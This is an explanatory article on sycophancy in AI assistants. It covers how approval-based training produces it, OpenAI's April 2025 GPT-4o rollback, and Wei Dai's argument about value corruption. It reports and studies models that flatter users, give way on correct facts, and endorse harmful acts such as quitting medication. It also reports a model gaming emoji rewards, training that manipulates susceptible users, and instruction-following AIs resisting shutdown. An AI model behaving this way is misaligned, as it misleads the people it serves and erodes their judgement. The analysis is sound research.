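# Sycophancy and the corruption of human values by AI assistants that follow instructions

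## How assistants learn to please, and what value corruption means

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Researchers have measured it in assistants from several companies, and most of these researchers attribute it to training that uses people's approval.

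Alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Since 2018, some writers in the field have argued that AI meant to serve human values could damage those values. This older, more general concern is called value corruption. Sycophancy is the most concrete way observed so far that it might happen.

### Where approval enters training

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no settled way of dealing with a user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages. Engineers first fine-tune the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training software gives each one a score, called the reward signal. An update makes high-scoring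 answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) follows much the same order. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves.

Developers ask people to judge advice and conversation because nobody can write a program that checks them the way one can check a sum. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Crowdworkers read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, and use its predictions as a reward signal. The usual formula gives each answer a score r and sets the probability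 that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The formula does not distinguish an answer that people chose because it was right from one that they chose because it agreed with them.

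Ordinary users' reactions can enter training by the same route. These reactions are expressed approval, meaning whatever a user signals in the moment through a thumbs-up, a choice between answers or a return visit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test using the heart emoji, which users of Meta's chatbot attach to about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would earn a heart, then added its predictions to the existing reward signals for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, while its helpfulness and safety scores fell somewhat. When hearts were weighted too heavily, the model began closing conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending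 Love!", which were an easy way to collect hearts.

Developers know these signals are crude. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the stated goal of raising engagement. The team still based its main reward on trained annotators' comparisons and used predicted user reactions only as a supporting signal, because the user data stayed noisy after heavy filtering. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025.

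*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can amplify raters' slight preference for answers that agree with the user. In the paper's idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, answers that endorse the claim score one point higher than answers that correct it, and β is 1. After training, the model endorses the claim about 40% of the time. A model that almost never endorsed the claim before training would hardly change. On this account, training magnifies a bias already present in the reward, which comes from the people who compared the answers.

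The strength of that original bias is less certain than the usual account implies. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, and no single feature changed them by more than about six percentage points. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on three datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by a margin of 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets,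 and the margin was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

Where users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, however, the Chatbot Arena margin rose to 23.4 points, while in Community Alignment it was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena voters are the closest of the three groups to ordinary users judging their own conversations, so their votes matter most for a company that trains on such users' approval. The contrast also suggests that the margin depends heavily on whom developers ask and what kind of judgement they ask for.

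Language models now do some of the grading in training, and they can add to the pressure from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a model grader favour agreement. Grading instructions that stressed those values made a small model agree wrongly about three percentage points more often than instructions that played them down. Putting a user profile before the question had a larger effect, about seven points across 14 finished models.

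### The forms of sycophancy

Human flatterers usually want something. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that an assistant has no such motive, and that its flattery emerges from training data and objectives that favour agreement. The word "sycophancy" therefore describes a pattern in the answers and implies nothing about intent. Sycophancy also differs from hallucination, the usual term for answers with no basis in fact, because a sycophantic answer can be accurate in every detail and still be slanted to please. Agreement is often correct, and users who are right should be told so.

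Researchers have studied agreement with false claims more than any other form of sycophancy. In one exchange that Sharma and colleagues report, a user asks ChatGPT which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly names China. When the user expresses doubt and asks whether it is sure, ChatGPT apologises and changes its answer to India. Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model of that period, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in the same kind of test.

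Assistants also endorse what users have done. Suppose a man writes that he secretly read his partner's messages and asks whether he was wrong, and the assistant replies that he was only protecting himself. Researchers can't look up the right answer to such a question, so they compare assistants' answers with people's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law.

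Flattery of users or their work is a separate form of sycophancy, since an assistant can overpraise someone while disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the praise a model gives minus the praise the situation warrants. Praise suits a five-year-old who gets a sum right, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also congratulated an engineer, who needed no praise for a similar sum. Across the test, 12.0% of that model's answers contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rate was much higher where no answer key exists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its replies to moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% of its replies on economics.

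A model that scores high on one form of sycophancy may score low on another. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a test of giving way on facts, but the least on a test of validation in personal advice. They also surveyed 106 experts, nearly 89% of whom agreed that learning from people's preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. The preference data alone would not support that much confidence. The experts disagreed a good deal about which behaviours count as sycophancy, especially softened feedback and a deferential tone. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that researchers broadly agree that giving way on substance is bad, whereas their view of a validating manner depends on context.

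Agreeing with a user about a fact is probably the form of sycophancy least relevant to values. It can leave the user with a wrong answer about rice, for example. Endorsing a user's conduct bears on what they think they owe to others, and it is also harder to set a standard for when such an answer is sycophantic.

### Following instructions and serving values

Developers aim largely for instruction-following and do not intend to build flatterers. An instruction-following AI carries out what its user or operator (the business that runs the product) means by their instructions, rather than acting on its own picture of human values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company's goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. Models should instead follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers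 and users. The company reasons that if models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of the social good, OpenAI would be deciding what is moral for everyone. The same framework makes avoiding sycophancy a default.

The alternative, value alignment, is to give an AI human values and have it pursue them. For example, if Anna asks an assistant to write to her brother Tom withdrawing his Christmas invitation, an instruction-following assistant writes the message she intends, perhaps after asking how final it should sound. A value-aligned assistant might conclude that the family would be happier reconciled, and then argue with her, soften the wording or decline.

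Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, expects developers of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) to rely on instruction-following because it is easier to train for and leaves them in control. Current training already mixes instruction-following with other objectives, such as refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that the approach tolerates more error, because an AI that reliably rejects rogue actions can be safe without having exactly the right long-term goals.

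Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let the people in charge of it correct, redirect or shut it down. Herd explains why an instruction-following AI may lack this disposition, even though "stop" is an instruction. An AI trained to complete the last instruction it received has a reason to resist the next one, which would prevent it from finishing. Herd tentatively suggests ranking openness to future instructions above the current task, and obedience to a shutdown order above both. Corrigibility of this kind keeps people able to correct the AI but does not keep their judgement sound, and an instruction-following system depends on that judgement throughout.

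### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is something a person takes to be true. Anna believes that Tom has done nothing for their father. A preference ranks one option above another, and Anna would rather have Christmas without Tom than with him. A value is something a person cares about in its own right, and Anna cares that people in a family treat each other fairly. Her preference depends on both her belief and her value, because leaving Tom out seems fair given what she believes about him.

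Now suppose that Tom has been paying for the night nurse. Anna complains about him to an assistant and mentions the nurse's bills. A more careful assistant would have asked who pays them, but this one agrees that Tom has shirked his share, and Anna becomes surer of something false. This is belief corruption, a change that makes a person's beliefs less accurate but leaves their basic values intact. Anna cares about fairness as much as before, so she would probably invite Tom again if she learned about the payments.

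Preference corruption is a deeper change, one that alters what a person cares about in a way they would reject on reflection. Suppose that over many months the assistant praises each of Anna's grievances as self-respect, until she no longer cares about being fair to Tom. Learning about the nurse then makes no difference to her. Checking whether a preference recovers once the facts are corrected is therefore a rough way to tell the two kinds of corruption apart. A change of values is not corrupt just because it happened in conversation with a machine, since Anna might decide for good reasons that she has given her family too much. The change should be judged by her reflective values, the things she would endorse caring about after informed and unpressured thought.

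This distinction doesn't show up in expressed approval. Anna may give a thumbs-up both to the reply that misleads her about Tom and to the reply that gradually weakens her sense of fairness, and a training process records both as successes. An assistant meant to serve people's preferences may change those preferences and then serve the changed ones, and those people may be entirely satisfied.

Wei Dai, a writer on alignment, raised an early version of this worry in 2018, before anyone had measured sycophancy in a commercial assistant. Researchers have since measured it. How far do their findings support the worry, and which parts do they not address?

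## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its aftermath

The best-documented episode of sycophancy in a commercial assistant lasted less than a week. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything they told it. OpenAI later wrote that by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

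Users posted some alarming replies from the model. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left a family that was sending radio signals through the walls. The model answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (VentureBeat, 2025). Another user asked about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) records that the model called the idea genius and, according to the user, recommended investing $30,000. A third asked about his IQ in ungrammatical, misspelled English, and the model estimated it at 130 to 145.

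The first and third of these messages were written to test how far the model would go. They show that it would endorse some very bad ideas, but not how often ordinary users received such replies. VentureBeat also quoted a Reddit user whose friend had been asking ChatGPT about relationship troubles. The user wrote that the assistant used to be good at this, but now it confirmed every negative thought and recommended breaking up. That account is second-hand but closer to everyday use. It also fits OpenAI's description of the update, which included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as well as flattery.

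### How several improvements produced a fault

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model sycophantic when combined. Engineers had wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (the details ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier conversations).

One change in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. These votes are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

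This can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal. As a hypothetical example, suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal, but the flattering answer wins by 1.5 points on users' votes. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and the votes have 10%, the frank answer leads by 0.75 points overall. With equal weights, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points, and training begins to favour flattery.

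Memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Other accounts from inside the company give a slightly different cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI published on 29 April, three days before the fuller one, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) similarly reported that the teams that examined the update concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

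Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, at first blamed the system prompt. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the wording from before and after Sunday night. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was temporary until the rollback was complete.

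Outsiders have had no way to check the diagnosis. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, noted three months after the update that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes. Neither of the company's two explanations describes a test that removed the changes one at a time to measure how much the votes contributed. The votes are a plausible main cause, given earlier findings that people prefer agreement, but their exact share is unknown.

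### Why the review let it through

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, asks experts to talk to the model, and checks it for dangerous answers. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and tracking their votes, their choices between answers, and how much they use ChatGPT.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Several versions reached the A/B test, and the one that staff called HH did best by a clear margin, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models already discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

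Some expert testers sensed that the model was slightly off. OpenAI said these testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But the newspaper's sources said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to users' positive signals than to the expert testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

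The votes and return visits that decided the release are both forms of expressed approval. Approval had helped cause the fault in training, and it then counted as evidence that the model was ready. Such a test could not have caught the problem, because a more flattering model would tend to score better. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in 2023, argued on X that models like this were the inevitable result of using A/B tests to shape their personalities. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since OpenAI's experts noticed the problem and the company could have listened to them.

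### What OpenAI restored and what it changed

The rollback left ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users with a model that was still sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified it as GG, a late March update and one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The speed of the rollback has some bearing on whether sycophancy can be corrected, but the company had undone only the latest of two sycophantic updates.

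OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try models before release. It said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but did not promise to stop training on users' votes. Weighting long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people tire of, but would do less about flattery they continue to enjoy.

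OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct remedy. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to train the model against it. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These reductions were measured against a version of GPT-4o in use months after the rollback, so the rollback had evidently left a good deal of sycophancy in place.

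### Withdrawal, return and retirement

Willison (2025) pointed out at the time that GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT without notice. When Altman and colleagues took questions on Reddit the next day, the most persistent theme was grief for the old model. TechRadar's *'We hear you'* quotes a user who wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman agreed that day to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Thurrott's *ChatGPT's Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports that it reappeared over the weekend behind an option in the settings. On 12 August OpenAI put it back in the ordinary menu for all paying users, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. He also wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technologies.

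OpenAI now had a less sycophantic model that some of its customers disliked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. By late November, customers could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

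OpenAI (2026) later said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth had directly shaped two successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So tastes that people had formed at least partly by using one model influenced the design of later ones. Writers who worry about value corruption fear this kind of loop. But people might well endorse their liking for warmth on reflection, and a warm assistant can still tell people they are wrong.

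On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers have had access for longer, but OpenAI gave notice on 14 October 2026 that the last two text versions still available to them would shut down on 14 January 2027.

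### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users who wanted the model back organised under the name Keep4o. Their main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. On 28 February, more than thirty supporters held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others had already started building imitations of the model at home.

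The campaigners' demands shrank over time. They first wanted GPT-4o restored and later asked OpenAI to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, so that others could run it. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group requested the weights of the March 2025 version, which dates from the same month as GG. Failing that, it asked OpenAI to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October.

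Campaigners also disputed the 0.1% figure, arguing in a smaller petition that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users could not select GPT-4o. The objection is reasonable, because a share of all users understates demand for a model that only paying users could choose. OpenAI has also estimated attachment to ChatGPT as a whole. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, 0.15% of users showed what it called potentially heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.2 million people.

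Studies of the campaign found several motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had built working routines around GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative and less reliable. Some wrote as though they had lost a trusted colleague, and others objected on principle to a company choosing for them. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected Japanese and English comments from just after the August withdrawal. One person had "cried all morning", while another calmly compared the two models' performance. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the largest group of themes, users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI, accounted for 30% of the posts the researchers could classify. People who post about a model's removal are unlikely to be typical of its users.

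*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) offers a more worrying interpretation, citing a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence people until they actively oppose its removal. It also suggests that the campaign could be grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. Complaints about creativity and disrupted work fit that suggestion poorly, though they do not rule it out for other users. The paper's authors knew of no published study that had measured the campaign's claims.

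The campaign also does not show what users thought of the April update, which was in general use for only a few days, whereas many campaigners had known GPT-4o for more than a year. Missing a familiar assistant does not in itself mean that a user's preferences have been corrupted.

### What nobody measured

The evidence from April 2025 consists mainly of model replies that users posted, OpenAI's description of how its test users rated the model, and accounts of the decisions to release and withdraw it. OpenAI has not published the ratings. No one measured users' beliefs or values before and after they used the update.

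OpenAI could have used the A/B test to do so by asking users of the new and old versions the same questions, for example about a quarrel they had described to ChatGPT or a risky plan they were considering. The previous autumn, it had run a similar month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But that study predated the update, and its findings concerned well-being.

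Georgetown Law asked in its brief how OpenAI had informed the people who received the sycophantic replies. Contacting these users would also have let researchers ask whether they changed their opinions of their plans, their families or themselves after learning that the model had been flattering them.

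## The case that assistants built to please corrupt human values

In December 2018 the programmer Wei Dai published a short post about two problems that he thought alignment researchers were neglecting. The first was how an AI that works as its makers intend could avoid damaging the values it is meant to serve. The second was how people could protect their values from AIs that somebody else had set to change them. The post does not mention flattery, but its reasoning gives a strong case for treating sycophancy as a threat to what people care about, as well as to the accuracy of their beliefs.

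### Human judgement as a learned function

A machine-learning system learns from examples and is dependable only on inputs that resemble them. Its performance often drops when the inputs change, as when a program that learned to recognise pedestrians in daylight is used at night. Researchers call such a change distributional shift. Performance can drop much further when someone searches for inputs that the system gets wrong. For instance, an attacker can make an image classifier label a picture of a cat as a lorry by altering a few pixels, although the picture looks unchanged to a person. Such an input is an adversarial example.

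Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgements to be free of these weaknesses. One can think of these judgements as a function that takes a situation and rates how good or bad it is. Evolution and upbringing formed this function on a fairly narrow range of situations, and outside that range its ratings may be close to random. Dai calls the resulting failures human safety problems. The comparison with machine learning persuaded him that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations, and often behave badly outside it. He had previously assumed that human flaws were like software bugs, which show up only in rare cases.

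In one of his examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and has to decide whether switching it off would be wrong. Gut instinct isn't based on experience of anything like this. Leaving the game running could also be wrong. If the player should switch it off, running it uses resources that could do more good elsewhere.

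One commenter doubted that values could be mistaken in this way. A classifier is wrong about the cat because there really is a cat, but a person's values seem to be the standard by which one would judge them. Dai had no formal answer, but replied that some values are clearly more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child about familiar situations, or can defend with deep philosophical reasons, deserves more respect than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain, and a random verdict on an alien situation looks more like the latter. This reply relies on something like reflective values, since it treats a verdict as an error if the person would withdraw it after careful thought. Readers who reject that standard will not accept much of what follows.

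Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback, agreed that some inputs make people behave badly. He asked what else the comparison added, since the remedies for people would differ so much from those for software. Dai answered that the comparison called for much greater distrust of human judgement. So they disagreed about how common the dangerous inputs are, and Dai offered an intuition about that but no measurement.

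### Four routes to unintended corruption

Dai described four ways in which a well-meaning AI might corrupt people's values. None of them requires the AI to disobey anyone.

An AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. Dai's November 2025 list of concerns, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives the example of power over future space colonies or vast virtual worlds. He adds that power might reveal what such people were like all along more than it corrupts them.

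AI could also invent options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as more powerful versions of video games and social media. Dai accepted that people would invent new addictions without AI, but he worried that AI would speed up their invention more than it sped up anyone's understanding of how to handle them.

A third danger arises when an AI tries to find out what people want. It might test many possibilities and keep the ones people like best. Some of these will be good for people, and others will be things they overrate. If the AI measures only how much people like each one, it cannot tell the two apart, and it is in effect searching for adversarial examples to human values.

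Finally, people may ask an AI for moral arguments and get one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Anna, for example, might ask for the best case that she owes her brother nothing. An assistant could write a brilliant argument in good faith, and she might never find the flaw.

Sycophancy resembles several of these, since praise is hard to resist and a sycophantic assistant will supply justifications on request. It most closely resembles the search for what people like, because training on ratings searches the answers a model might write for those that people rate highly. If flattery scores well, training can produce it without anyone asking for it.

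Searching many answers for the one a user rates highest magnifies the user's errors of judgement. Suppose each rating is the sum of the answer's real quality, as the user's reflective values would measure it, and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. On average, the top-rated of 100 answers will then be about 1.8 units better than a typical answer, and the user will overrate it by another 1.8. A user who made no errors would have found an answer 2.5 units better than typical. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of two units, the gain in quality shrinks to 1.1 units and the overrating grows to 4.5. The search improves the answer in both cases, so a sycophantic assistant can still be useful to the people it flatters.

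Real ratings do contain errors of this sort. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and preference models sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. However, they also found that the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had probably contributed. And when they used the same preference model to pick the highest-scoring of many answers, some forms of sycophancy fell substantially. Selecting answers by score can amplify only the errors in the scores, and on some questions the honest answer evidently scored higher.

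### How far a case of flattery supports the argument

To get from flattering answers to corrupted values, the argument needs five premises:

1. What people approve of in the moment differs systematically from what their reflective values would favour.
2. Training on approval finds these differences and exploits them.
3. Some of the differences are errors in judging value, and not only errors of fact.
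4. Living with the resulting answers changes what people care about, in ways they would reject on reflection.
5. Nothing corrects the change in time.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is good evidence that approval and considered judgement can differ. Users in OpenAI's test preferred the new version, but within days of its release many others were complaining about it, and OpenAI described its replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Since the people who complained may not have been the ones who liked it in the test, the episode does not show that individuals changed their minds. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A different rater would presumably be less influenced by the wish to be right. If Schulman is right, the gap between approval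 and reflective values comes partly from how companies collect ratings, and they could reduce it.

The update also supports the claim that training exploits such differences, but less firmly, because that claim rests on OpenAI's own diagnosis. Cheng and colleagues, whom TIME quotes, expect the pressure to continue. They warn that people's liking for validation creates "perverse incentives" for people to rely more on sycophantic models and for developers to train more of them.

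We can learn much less from flattery about errors in judging value. The man who secretly read his partner's messages and liked hearing that he was only protecting himself may have the facts wrong, or he may want comfort and know that he is getting it. His sense of right and wrong has not failed in either case. To show such a failure, researchers would need people who know the relevant facts, approve of some conduct after talking to an assistant, and condemn it after thinking about it without pressure.

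The comparison with machine learning is incomplete as an argument that people's values change. An adversarial example makes a classifier wrong about one picture but doesn't change the classifier, which can still recognise other pictures. Lasting damage requires the system to learn from the bad inputs, which engineers treat as a separate problem called data poisoning. People do learn from conversations, so an assistant that praises the same attitude every day could plausibly change their values. But evidence about what models write cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how people learn.

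The April case supports the last premise least, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the flattery was blatant enough for users to mock. Dai's argument is about influence that feels like good advice, and a quick reaction to crude flattery is only weak evidence that people would notice such influence.

### Deliberate manipulation

Dai's second problem involves AIs that try to change people's values. He expected a world with many AIs, some aligned to nobody and others to different owners. Anyone who could make others share their goals would benefit, and might do it even if the others lost more than the manipulator gained. An AI perfectly aligned to Alice will not stop her from using it to change Bob's values.

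He thought attack would be easier than defence because its success is easy to measure. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values or become more useful to the attacker, and an AI can use that measure to practise. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and honest discussion, and nobody knows how to write a test for that. Cutting off all contact with outsiders would work, but it would also prevent conversations that might improve people's values.

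This particularly disadvantages people who are unsure of their values. Someone who wants only the glory of their god, to use one of Dai's examples, can tell an AI to block every message that might change their mind. Dai couldn't give that instruction, because he thinks his moral views still need work.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who discussed the post with Dai, asked why he had singled out the corruption of values. Competing AIs could do many bad things, and Shah preferred to avoid such a competition altogether, although he admitted that this looked very hard. Dai replied that advanced AIs might be good at bargaining, which would prevent most kinds of conflict, but that the terms would still reflect each side's strength and so tend to favour those with simple values. In *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018), Shah called this plausible but was not confident either way.

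A flattering assistant does not fit this description, since nobody at OpenAI was trying to give users new values. But it shares the feature that makes attack easy, because thumbs-up votes and return visits are easy to count and train on. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used simulations to study how training on users' ratings can reward a model for manipulating the most susceptible users.

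Individual users also have difficulty defending themselves, and alignment writers have since disagreed about how heavy users of these models should do it. One, who had twice taken a week off from the models to talk to people instead, advised users to insist on honesty and learn to detect increasingly subtle deceptions. Another thought this advice was harmful, because a user who keeps pushing back until no more deceptions turn up has more likely reached the limit of what they can detect than eliminated the deceptions.

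### Whether reasoning would catch the errors

Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly as well as react. He expected quick intuitions about value to be horribly wrong outside familiar environments, but he saw no clear reason to expect the same of careful thought. Explicit reasoning has worked well in settings very different from the ones humans evolved in. An image classifier, by contrast, can fail on adversarial examples that are very close to the pictures it learned from.

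Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and friendly company. In the short run it is often wrong, and a persuasive but mistaken argument is an adversarial example for reasoning. He agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, since people feel confused when the two conflict. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want, or people can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases in which some people had already got past this safeguard in others. He thought it often held against ordinary human persuaders, but doubted that it would hold against an AI that searched much harder for ways around it. Shah agreed on balance, although he still found the case less clear for reasoning than for intuition.

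Another commenter trusted instinct more, arguing that if a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, people can still tell by gut feeling that killing so many is wrong. Dai replied with the example of the computer game, where people have no basis for a gut feeling.

Sycophancy seems well suited to defeating this kind of cross-check. When Anna's complaints about Tom begin to feel petty to her, a sycophantic assistant can reassure her that her feelings are valid and give her a reason to think she is right. Her intuition and her reasoning then agree, so she is left with no confusion that might make her reconsider. A friend who knew Tom might disagree with both her intuition and her reasoning.

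### Who should correct the AI

Developers generally regard corrigibility as a safety feature because it lets people stop or repair an AI that goes wrong. Dai argued that it can also conflict with safety, because an AI that defers to people inherits their human safety problems, including any that it has caused. If a user who has grown used to flattery tells an assistant to stop disagreeing, a fully corrigible assistant complies, and the user loses one of the few remaining checks on their judgement. Another alignment writer similarly worried that, with the help of a corrigible superintelligence, people might settle into a life of uninterrupted bliss before considering whether they cared about animal suffering.

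Christiano saw no conflict. He pointed out that an AI is always corrigible by somebody, and that Dai's argument suggests only that people in the real world may be the wrong choice. The AI could instead answer to an idealised human, an imagined version of a person who lives somewhere safe and familiar, has every basic need met, and faces strange new experiences only when ready for them. The AI would work out what that person would decide.

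Shah at first preferred real people to idealised ones, because real people have to live with the consequences. He mentioned the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. An idealised human in comfortable surroundings might never learn what Hitchens learned. Christiano replied that idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and Shah accepted the point.

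Dai objected that even idealised humans might not be safe. He thought it might be safer to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build it into an AI explicitly, so that the AI could work out for itself what people's values imply. He was pessimistic about anyone managing this in time. Shah was too, arguing that thousands of years of human effort to work out what is good have produced little consensus.

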